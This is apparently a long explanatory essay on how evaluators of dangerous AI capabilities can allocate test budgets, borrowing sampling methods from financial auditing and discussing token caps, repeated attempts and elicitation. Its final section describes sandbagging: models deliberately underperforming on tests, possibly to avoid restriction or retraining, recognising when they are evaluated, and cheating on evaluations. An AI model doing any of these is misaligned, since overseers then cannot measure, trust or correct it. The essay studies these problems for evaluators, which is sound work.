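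Once a test shows that the model can carry out a cyberattack, more tests of the same claim add little, so the evaluator can move the rest of the cyber budget elsewhere. Under the third rule, there is a 53% chance of such a finding. If the evaluator ran the tests one after another and stopped testing for a capability as soon as a test showed that the model had it, an average of about $85,000 of the $400,000 would be left to reassign.

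Stopping early because the results look safe is harder to justify. An evaluator who checks after every batch and stops the first time the results look safe gives a dangerous model many chances to pass by luck. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, concludes that reliable early stopping needs a valid sequential rule, meaning one whose error rate accounts for the repeated checks. The evaluator also has to write the rule down before the first result comes in.

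### What adaptive testing has saved

Several research groups have measured how much evaluators save by letting early results guide later tests. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* replayed 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o airline agent in 70 scenarios. Each scenario had a fixed impact score, from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an action the agent could not undo). The method is a form of Thompson sampling, a standard solution to "bandit" problems, which involve learning which options work best while choosing between them. For each scenario, the program keeps a range of plausible failure rates, draws one at random and multiplies it by the impact score. It then runs the scenario with the highest result and updates that scenario's range. Scenarios with few trials have wide ranges, so they still get picked now and then.

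With 50 trials, this method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that an all-knowing tester could have found, compared with 25% for an even split. It found five times as much per dollar and cut the share of trials spent on scenarios that never failed from 34% to 3%. A much simpler rule, which usually picked the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, reached 82%. With 700 trials, the adaptive methods found nearly all of the impact-weighted failures, while the even split found 81%.

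These savings probably overstate what a safety evaluator would get. Roughly two in five trials in the even split ended in failure, so the program could quickly identify where failures were common. The rare successes that matter most in safety tests give almost no early signal. The score also counted every repeated failure of the same scenario, whereas a safety evaluator gains little from showing the same capability twice.

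Other methods aim to find the best of several candidates. *Successive halving* gives every candidate a small test, drops the weaker half and repeats with the rest. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that, on the software benchmark SWE-bench, successive halving reached its target for choosing a good agent with 6.55% of the cost of testing everything, though the advantage narrowed when the cost of each run was unknown beforehand. Stopping once the predicted improvements became small saved 16 percentage points of the budget, but the quality score for the selection fell from 0.756 to 0.614. The paper warns that an early stop may only mean that the benchmark doesn't separate the candidates.

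*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) gives each candidate an index that weighs the possible gain from another test against its cost, and uses the index to choose the next test and decide when to stop. On four public benchmarks, this method often picked a candidate close to the best at a small fraction of the full cost. A safety evaluator would have to change the goal of both methods, because safety evaluation aims to find every capability above its threshold, not only the model's best one.

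The largest reported savings come from adaptive question sets. These use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applied it to language models, using a model's earlier answers to choose later questions. The program picks questions that separate models well and that the current model has about an even chance of getting right. All else equal, such a question provides about five times as much information as one the model has a 95% chance of getting right. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried this on six safety benchmarks, including a set of biology questions related to weapons. Wherever they could closely reproduce the full ranking of models, they needed at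 least 80% fewer prompts. On one benchmark of 5,694 prompts, the reduction was 99.9%, which leaves about six.

The method preserves only a ranking, and it also relies on difficulty estimates from earlier models. Ling and colleagues report that when a new model is much stronger, the advantage of methods based on past results can shrink until random sampling does about as well. Agent tests have the same problem. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the much smaller savings there come from keeping only tasks with past success rates of 30% to 70%. That filter would remove every task that no earlier model has completed, and those tasks are the most likely to reveal a newly dangerous capability.

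Evaluators can also save money within a single task. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops an agent's run partway and predicts the outcome from what the agent has done so far, using reference answers and records of other agents. The method seems better suited to screening than to a final test, because an agent that recovers late from a poor start would count as a failure.

Staged testing also takes longer because each round has to finish before the next can begin. Ling and colleagues list this delay among the main drawbacks of adaptive methods. An evaluator with two weeks of access may have time for only two or three rounds. It makes sense to run all the screens at once in the first few days and to book specialists for the second stage before knowing which capability they will test.

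## What does a sample with no successes prove?

Many tests for dangerous capabilities end with the model failing every task. How reassuring that is depends on how many tasks the evaluator ran, how they chose them and how much the tasks have in common. Auditors have the same problem when they check a few dozen documents and find nothing wrong, and they have standard methods for judging how strong that evidence is.

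### How many failures are enough?

Auditors use attribute sampling to estimate how often a yes-or-no event happens, such as a payment going out without the required approval. In an example from the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor can tolerate a control failing 5% of the time, checks 60 items and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 5%, each item would have a 95% chance of passing, so the chance of all 60 passing would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The PCAOB accepts this risk as low enough, but warns that the risk may be too high if the sample contains two or more failures. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer failures about 42% of the time.

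An evaluator can use the same calculation for a model's successes. If the model succeeds at a rate *r* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*).

For small rates this is close to 3/*r*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The table rounds each sample size up to the next whole number.

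| Success rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all failures | Successes at that rate in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 |

A model that fails 2,995 times in a row could still succeed almost 10,000 times in ten million uses. To rule out a rate of one in ten million, the evaluator would need about 30 million attempts without a success. At two dollars a run, roughly what Kapoor and colleagues paid for their agent tests, that would cost about $60 million.

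The probability of a problem after a clean result also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand, so the 5%, like audit risk, is not that probability.

The formula also works in reverse. If *n* attempts produce no successes, the highest success rate that can't be ruled out is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports its results this way. Its automated evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, so its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13.9%. The evaluator passed because this limit was below the 20% tolerance set in advance, but the paper cautions that passing does not mean the evaluator never raises false alarms.

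When events are rare, a small sample will usually contain none. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls this the "empty-tail artifact" and reports an example from its own experiments, in which tools failed at random at preset rates. At the three lowest rates, none of the 90 sets of trials contained a failure. With 50 trials and a failure rate of 0.1%, a set has a 95% chance of containing none. On a graph, the effect under study could seem to have disappeared, when the model had no failures to react to.

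*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to eight sets of safety tests. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers, but the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to rule out a 0.1% rate. A model with a 0.1% rate would give no harmful answers to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time.

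Kaur also calculated how far a result should change the mind of an evaluator deciding between two possible rates, one twice the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, an AdvBench run with no harmful answers divides the odds of the higher rate against the lower by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by only 0.77, while a single harmful answer would multiply them by 1.54. When the higher rate is below roughly 0.13%, finding one harmful answer in 520 is stronger evidence than finding none.

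### Sampling by size

Attribute sampling treats a missing approval on a $10 payment the same as one on a $100,000 payment. To estimate how much money is misstated, auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, which gives every dollar the same chance of selection. The AICPA's guide calls this method probability-proportional-to-size sampling and says some auditors picture each dollar as a hook that snags the whole item containing it.

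Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $1 million, and the tolerable misstatement is $50,000. For a 5% risk, the auditor divides the tolerable misstatement by 3, the same 3 as in the rule of three. This gives a sampling interval of $16,667 and a sample of 60 dollars. The auditor picks a random starting point within the first $16,667, such as the 4,000th dollar, then takes every 16,667th dollar after it and checks the customer balances that contain those dollars. Any balance of $16,667 or more is certain to be in the sample, and a balance half that size has a 50% chance.

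If all the sampled balances are correct, the auditor can conclude, at a 5% risk, that the total is not overstated by more than $50,000. If a $100 balance is worth only $25, it is 75% wrong, and the auditor assumes its whole interval is 75% wrong, an error of $12,500. Under the AICPA's method, this one bad balance raises the upper limit on the error to about $72,000, which is above the tolerable amount. Auditors who expect a few errors therefore plan a larger sample.

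An auditor can also stratify, which means dividing the items into groups and sampling each group at a different rate. In an AICPA case study, an electrical supplier had 1,100 customer balances totalling $4.25 million. The auditor examined all five balances above $50,000, then sampled 73 of the 250 other balances of at least $3,000 (29%) and 37 of the 845 smaller ones (about 4%). The auditor found $8,050 of errors, which projected to $37,300 across all the balances, well below the tolerable error of $130,000.

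The PCAOB wants auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one large enough to exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself. The auditor removes these items from the sample and so doesn't have to generalise about them.

### Drawing tasks by potential harm

An evaluator can use potential harm in place of dollars. In an invented example, a pool of 500 hacking tasks has harm scores that add up to 3,000, and the evaluator has the budget to run about 60 tasks. The sampling interval is 3,000 / 60, or 50 points. A task with a score of 200, such as shutting down a simulated power grid, is certain to be selected. A task with a score of 25 has a 50% chance, and a task with a score of 1 has a 2% chance. If the model fails every selected task, the evaluator can conclude, at a 5% risk, that the tasks it could complete account for no more than 150 points,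 or 5% of the total.

Those 150 points could still include three tasks with scores of 49 each. If any one of them would change the release decision, a tolerance of 5% of the total is too high. The evaluator should run every task that serious and draw randomly from the rest.

Harm scores are also much less reliable than book values. GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, recommends monetary-unit sampling when auditors know each item's amount and the error can't exceed it. An invoice for $1,000 can't be overstated by more than $1,000, but a hacking task with a score of 1 could lead to far more harm than its score suggests. Monetary-unit sampling also never selects items with a balance of zero, so the AICPA has auditors test them separately if they matter. Likewise, an evaluator would never run a task they had scored as harmless unless they set aside part of the sample for such tasks.

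### No list of all possible tasks

These methods rely on a list of everything the auditor might select. GAO tells auditors to check that the list is complete, and doesn't allow them to sample from file drawers unless they have established that the drawers contain every item. The PCAOB suggests looking for sales missing from the books by starting from shipping documents, since goods that left the warehouse should appear as sales.

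Nobody has a list of everything people might ask a model to do, so a benchmark contains only the tasks its authors thought of, had time to write and could grade. If a model fails all 299 tasks it is given, the 1% limit applies at most to other tasks the same authors might have written in the same way. Kaur shows mathematically that a test with no successes puts no limit on the success rate in real use unless the evaluator can justify an assumption about how the two are related, because real use could consist almost entirely of a kind of request that makes up a tiny part of the test.

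Kaur also compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, by two measures. But the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

Evaluators have some equivalents of the shipping documents. They can draw tasks from logs of how people used an earlier model, reports of real attacks, or the duties of a professional hacker, none of which depend on what a benchmark's designers thought of. But users of an earlier model may have stopped asking for things it couldn't do, so its logs could contain few requests that test a newer model's new abilities.

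Evaluators often choose tasks by hand, for example because an expert thinks the model is likely to succeed at them. This is a sensible way to look for a capability, but GAO warns that results from hand-picked items apply only to those items. An evaluator can't use 60 failures on hand-picked tasks to put a 5% limit on the model's success rate across all hacking tasks. GAO does let auditors choose some items by hand and sample the rest.

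### Repeated attempts at the same task

The formula for *n* also assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose an evaluator runs 60 tasks five times each and the model fails all 300 attempts. If the model lacks a skill that a task needs, it will probably fail that task all five times, so the last four attempts add little evidence.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between groups, which here are the tasks. If each task has *m* attempts, the evaluator divides the total number of attempts by the design effect,

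1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

With five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 300 attempts carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. The upper limit on the success rate therefore rises from 1% to about 3%. Kaur calls using 100 in place of 300 in the formula only a rough method, and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives a limit of about 2.2% here.

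Adding more attempts at the same 60 tasks would not help much. With a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited repeats would be worth only 120 independent attempts by the rough method, while 300 different tasks run once each could be worth 300. But new tasks cost more than repeats, and their results may be correlated if the tasks come from the same template. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to widen the margin of error when questions are in related groups. If the results within each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single observation.

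The correlation can be large in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Published results often omit what a reader needs to make this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic used 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and found a response worse than a standard refusal for four of the prompts. This puts the share of prompts that can produce such a response between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were harmful.

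It's even easier to overstate the sample size in red-teaming. If an expert sends a model 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last answer, Kaur counts this as one attempt. A second independent attempt would need a fresh start, for example with a different expert who hasn't seen the first one's results.

A few such attempts can still provide strong evidence. Suppose that an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of models that have a capability and 10% of those that don't, perhaps because graders sometimes mistake a plausible plan for a workable one. One failed campaign then divides the odds that a model has the capability by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 failures to provide equally strong evidence that a model's success rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign succeeded against 85% of models without the capability, five failed campaigns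 would provide less evidence than one does when that rate is 10%. Evaluators can estimate how often a campaign succeeds against models with the capability by running it on models with planted skills, but Kaur found that developers almost never report this estimate. The estimate will also be too high for a model that is hiding what it can do.

### When one success is enough

Auditors care about the rate of errors because many small errors can add up to a large one, but an evaluator often wants to know whether a model can do something at all. If a model breaks into a well-defended network once in 60 attempts, its success rate is under 2%, but it has still shown that it can break in.

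The evaluator first has to check that the success was real. The grader may have made a mistake, or the model may have guessed a password or reproduced a solution from its training data. If a procedure has a 1% chance of reporting a success for a model without the capability, one reported success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by up to 100. Repeating the success under new conditions helps to rule out these other explanations.

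After that, the rate matters mainly because it determines how many attempts an attacker would need. An attacker whose model succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 299 attempts. An evaluator needs the same number of attempts to rule out a 1% rate, because both calculations use the same formula. At $2 each, the attacker's 299 attempts would cost about $600. A 1% success rate is much less useful to an attacker if each attempt takes months in a laboratory or alerts the defenders.

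The evaluator therefore has to consider how many times an attacker could try. To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the evaluator has to rule out a success rate above about 0.05% per attempt, which takes roughly 5,840 attempts with no successes. In general, for this 5% limit, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, assuming each attempt gets as much computing power as the attacker would use. This is rarely affordable for agent tasks.

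### Learning more from each attempt

One response is to test each prompt many more times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four models about 90 prompts covering 18 kinds of risk. Broadwater was measuring how reliably the models refuse harmful requests, not their capabilities, but the sampling problem is the same. Each model first answered every prompt three times, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then up to 100 times.

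With three answers per prompt, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978, where 1 is perfect. With 100 answers per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma failed 19.5% of the time. The share of prompts with no failures also fell for every model. An evaluator should expect this drop because a prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three times in a row, but less than a 1% chance of passing 100 times in a row.

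The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, however, because the benchmark gave half credit for an answer that neither helped nor clearly refused, while the second test counted it as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish, and only 1.3% of its answers were harmful, compared with 5.4% for Gemma. On the benchmark's scale, the 100-answer results would be about 0.92 and 0.88. Collecting more answers should make an average more precise without lowering it, so a difference in grading may explain part of the remaining gap.

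Repeated sampling can also help predict behaviour that has not yet appeared. A prompt that fails to produce a dangerous answer may still have a small chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt with a 1 in 100 chance is much more worrying than one with a 1 in a billion chance, although a single attempt at either will probably produce no dangerous answer.

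Their method takes the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and plots those probabilities on a special logarithmic scale. On this scale, the most extreme values tend to fall along a straight line as the number of prompts grows, so extending the line forecasts the highest probability in a much larger set.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated prompts asking for instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give a specific harmful answer, and used results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues report 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler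 method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. A smaller experiment checked whole answers for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, but counting successes would often have given the evaluator nothing to extrapolate from. The forecasts assume that the later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so they don't solve the problem of the missing list. Attackers may also change their prompts as they learn what works. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the original test set, whereas deployed models receive billions of queries.

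Another method, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. *SCARCE* (2026) adapts it to language models by learning to score how close each output is to a failure. According to the paper, ordinary subset simulation needs roughly 100,000 samples for an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, while plain random sampling needs 10 million.

An evaluator could try something similar with a network attack that has three stages. If the model completes each stage 10% of the time, it will complete the whole attack in 1 run out of 1,000, and 300 full runs would have a 74% chance of containing no successes. But if the evaluator starts 100 runs at each stage, they should see about ten successes at each and can multiply the three rates to estimate the rate for the whole attack. Runs of the second and third stages have to start from positions that the model reached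 by itself, because a position prepared by an expert may be easier to continue from.

Jones and colleagues' method is harder to use for long tasks. They could usually calculate the probability of a specific answer without generating it, but an agent can complete a task in countless ways, so the evaluator would have to estimate each probability from repeated runs. Running o1 on one PaperBench paper cost $400, so 100 runs on each of the 20 papers would cost $800,000.

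## How much effort does one test need before a failure means anything?

An evaluator who sees 299 failures in a row can rule out a success rate above 1%, but only for attempts like the ones in the test. If the evaluator stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and the task takes 30 million, even a very capable model will fail all 299 times. Evaluators therefore have to decide both how many capabilities to test and how deeply to test each one.

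### Scores rise with the computing budget

AISI studied this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) by giving models far more tokens than most tests allow. The main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model tried each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five times without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and it summarised its earlier work when an attempt grew too long for its context window. The study also used AISI's existing results on 71 short hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and on the simulated network attack, with up to 100 million.

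According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks, or roughly six, only with 10 million tokens or more. They needed at least 30 million tokens to finish the network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI also estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon for hacking, measured in human working time, rose from about 2 hours to 14 when AISI raised the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million.

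Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the past year's progress looked about 60% steeper at the higher cap. An evaluator who estimates inherent risk from a trend in capped scores may therefore underestimate both how capable models are now and how fast they are improving.

AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, at least in hacking and software engineering. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including complete network attacks.

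The effect varies a lot between benchmarks. The table shows how much McFadyen and colleagues gained by going beyond the usual budget, averaged across models. The last column gives the total budget at which ten shorter attempts began to find more solutions than one long attempt.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain in points | Ten attempts beat one from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
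| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 219,000 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 23–30 million |

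On HealthBench, the clearest counterexample, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, so a longer attempt would have cost hundreds of times as much for almost no gain. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Scores on the two software benchmarks also improved little, but mainly because their usual budgets are already large. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 tasks.

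More effort can make results worse. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that setting models to reason harder lowered accuracy in most runs on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard.

### The minimum informative budget

The minimum informative budget is the least computing effort at which a model's failure on a task says something about its ability. AISI is still working out how to define it in practice, by checking whether a model stops reaching harder tasks as its budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues used a simple measure of whether a score had levelled off:

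growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

Growth is the number of points a model would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. Growth below 1 point counted as levelling off. If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, growth is about 10 points, so the evaluator stopped too early. On the short hacking tasks, growth was still above 1 point for all ten models at 50 million tokens.

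This measure can mislead when a model scores zero. A model that needs 30 million tokens to finish an attack will score zero at both 1 million and 2 million, so its curve will look level. The evaluator can avoid this by estimating how long the task would take a person. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens, so an evaluator can learn almost nothing about a 20-hour attack from a zero at 2 million. Giving partial credit also helps. In AISI's 32-step network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped advancing well before the end even though it had tokens left, which is much better evidence of a real limit than a zero score.

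Evaluators should also check why each attempt ended. On TerminalBench, about 39% of the unsuccessful attempts with feedback ended because the model ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share was about 1%, and nearly all the rest ended because the model kept giving the same answer. An attempt that runs out of tokens is unfinished, so counting it as a failure overstates the evidence that the model lacks the ability.

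METR adds that an agent may plan differently if it expects to work for a day instead of a week. An evaluator therefore can't always use the start of a long attempt to learn what a model would do with a small budget.

Once attempts are long enough, the evaluator has to choose between extending them and starting new ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving from 100,000 tokens to 100 million, but beyond a certain length, several separate attempts gained more than one longer attempt. The last column of the table shows how much this length varies. It also seems to be getting longer, because newer models get more out of a single long attempt. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten shorter attempts than with one long one, even at the full 10 million tokens.

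### One deep test or five shallow ones

Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator has 500 million tokens to test a model in five areas, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has a dangerous capability in each. The evaluator can use all the tokens on one area or divide them equally among the five. A model with the capability succeeds in 25% of attempts that use 50 million tokens, but in only 0.5% of attempts that use 10 million.

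| | One deep test | Five shallow tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 in one area | 10 in each of five areas |
| Tokens per attempt | 50 million | 10 million |
| Detection risk in a tested area | 6% | 95% |
| Chance of the capability after a clean test | 2% | 29% |
| Capabilities found, on average | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The shallow plan has a 93% chance of producing five clean results, which might look reassuring in a report but would lower the chance that the model has at least one of the five capabilities only from 83% to 82%. The deep test leaves four areas untested, but it finds four times as many capabilities on average and gives a useful answer about the one area it covers.

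Which option finds more depends on how often a capable model would succeed in the shallow attempts. Above about 2%, the five shallow tests would find more on average than the deep one. If 10 million tokens were enough to reach the full 25%, the shallow tests would find five times as many. An evaluator who doesn't know that rate can run a few attempts at both lengths before committing the rest of the money.

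A minimum budget acts like a large set-up cost when an evaluator divides money between capabilities. In the earlier $400,000 example, suppose the evaluator learns nothing from the first $50,000 spent on cyberattack, or from the first $80,000 spent on each of biology and AI research. The best plan that tests all three has an expected loss of 4.53. Dropping biology and moving its money to the other two reduces the loss to 4.37, even though biology has the highest harm weight. With $420,000, testing all three is slightly better again. The evaluator should therefore look for another $20,000, or a cheaper way to test biology, before dropping it.

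### Can cheaper tests stand in for deep ones?

Evaluators could free up budget for deep tests by shortening the others. Question sets can shrink by a factor of 100 to 200. One project cut 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) predicted full scores closely from 5% of the questions, using the results of 30 earlier models to choose them.

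For agent benchmarks, keeping only tasks of medium difficulty cuts the number of tasks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. In *Beyond Outcomes*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) cut one benchmark from 800 tasks to 20 and another from 480 to 20, factors of 40 and 24, by also looking at how agents worked, such as how many steps they took and how often their tools failed. The predicted scores were off by about 4 points on average, and they put about nine in ten pairs of agents in the right order.

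A correct ranking is enough for a leaderboard, but it doesn't put an upper bound on how dangerous any of the models might be. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* tested agents with unfamiliar scaffolds on a web-navigation benchmark and found that the predicted ranking stayed close to the true one, but the predicted scores were worse than guessing the average for every agent. The paper advises against using its method for claims about absolute capability.

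Methods designed for ranking also leave out the hardest tasks, where a first success would matter most. A small random selection can easily miss them too. If 5 of the 480 tasks in the second benchmark were dangerous, a random selection of 20 would miss all five about 81% of the time. Even on the full benchmark, completing all five would raise a model's score by only about one percentage point.

Evaluators can also try to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) did this with a typical error of 6 points, but the error was 17 points for the biology set LAB-Bench and 22 for ResearchCodeBench, which tests whether models can write code for research. Such proxies therefore seem weakest in areas close to two of the main dangers. They are still useful for deciding where to test deeply. For example, if a new model scores 20 points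 higher than the last one on a short biology set, evaluators can test its biology skills in more depth.

### What the laboratory trial found

Hong and colleagues' trial of 153 novices cost almost five times the $400,000 budget. Even with models that had no safety filters, only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group that had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

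Other measures favoured the AI group, which had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range includes a small harmful effect, no effect and a doubling. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

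The trial was too small for the effect it was meant to measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few participants succeeded that the trial's detection risk was 64% for a doubling in the odds of success and 27% for a tripling. An evaluator who began with a 50% belief in a doubling and assumed a 5% chance of a false alarm should have lowered that belief only to about 40% after the negative result. Even a very expensive test can be too small for a negative result to mean much. A larger pilot study might have revealed the problem, and measuring progress through each step got more information from the same participants.

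Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A skilled user with a newer model might do much better. But the trial was easier in some ways than a real attack, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

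### Tools, access and the tester's skill

The novices' difficulties are a human version of under-elicitation, in which a model fails because of how someone used it. Professional testers have the same problem with scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the agent's strategy on a set of customer-service tasks, and GPT-4o's success rate moved by up to 27 percentage points. Some of that movement may be chance, because another model's score rose from 73% to 87% when the researchers repeated the same test.

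*Agent Evaluation Reliability* measured how well different scaffolds agreed on the ranking of models, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing research but only 0.15 on a web-navigation benchmark, although the second estimate is very uncertain. Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its average score. Two testers using different scaffolds could therefore report the same score while missing different dangerous abilities.

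Sometimes the test is broken. On two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues ran, about 40% of runs had errors in the test environment. An evaluator can check for this by first having a person, or a model known to have the skill, complete the task in the same environment.

Feedback can also raise a model's score. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit has worked, so a hacking test without feedback may make a model look less dangerous than it is. A test of advice on a long laboratory procedure may be more realistic without immediate feedback.

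Access can limit the depth of a test even when there is enough money. Guo and colleagues estimate that running Gemini 3.5 Flash on all 480 tasks of their second benchmark would take about 2.7 days with ten tasks running at once. A tester with a slow connection and one week of access might have to shorten the attempts, and one who can't turn off the model's refusals may not see the ability at all.

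Because these problems affect every attempt, the evaluator may gain more from a second method than from more attempts with the first. In the earlier example of ten deep attempts, each with a 25% chance of success, a 20% chance that the scaffold prevents the model from ever succeeding would raise detection risk from 6% to about 25%. If the evaluator instead makes five attempts with each of two scaffolds, and one scaffold's flaws don't make the other's more likely, detection risk falls to about 15% for the same number of tokens. A second scaffold helps only if the model is trying to succeed.

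## What if the model hides what it can do?

Checking a company's recorded debts, even all of them, can't reveal the ones it left out, so the PCAOB suggests that auditors look for those in later payments. A January payment to a supplier, for instance, may settle a December purchase that the company never recorded.

For an AI evaluator, the recorded items are the model's attempts at the test tasks. If a model can write a working exploit but deliberately submits broken ones, its record contains only failures, and more attempts will only add more failures. Normally, 299 straight failures would rule out a 1% success rate, but here they give no information about what the model could do if it tried.

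### Where concealment comes from

Sandbagging means hiding capabilities by underperforming on a test. A developer can cause a model to do this by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppresses it, so the model keeps the knowledge but no longer shows it in its answers. A developer might also train a model to stop refusing test questions, and the model might learn to give poor answers instead of refusing openly.

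A developer could also train a model to fail on purpose, perhaps to avoid the safeguards that a high score would require. This resembles fraud by a company's managers.

Finally, a model might decide on its own to underperform, after working out that a high score could lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. To underperform only on tests, the model has to recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, in which people use the model for real work.

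How an evaluator might find concealment depends on its source. A model that plans to fail may reveal the plan in its written reasoning, but a model with a trained habit of failing doesn't need to plan. Training records could expose concealment that was trained in by accident, but a developer that hid an ability deliberately would probably hide those records too.

Evaluators can also overestimate a model's abilities if it cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. An evaluator can catch this by checking how the model achieved each success, but that check can't uncover a hidden ability because there are no successes to examine.

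### The auditing game

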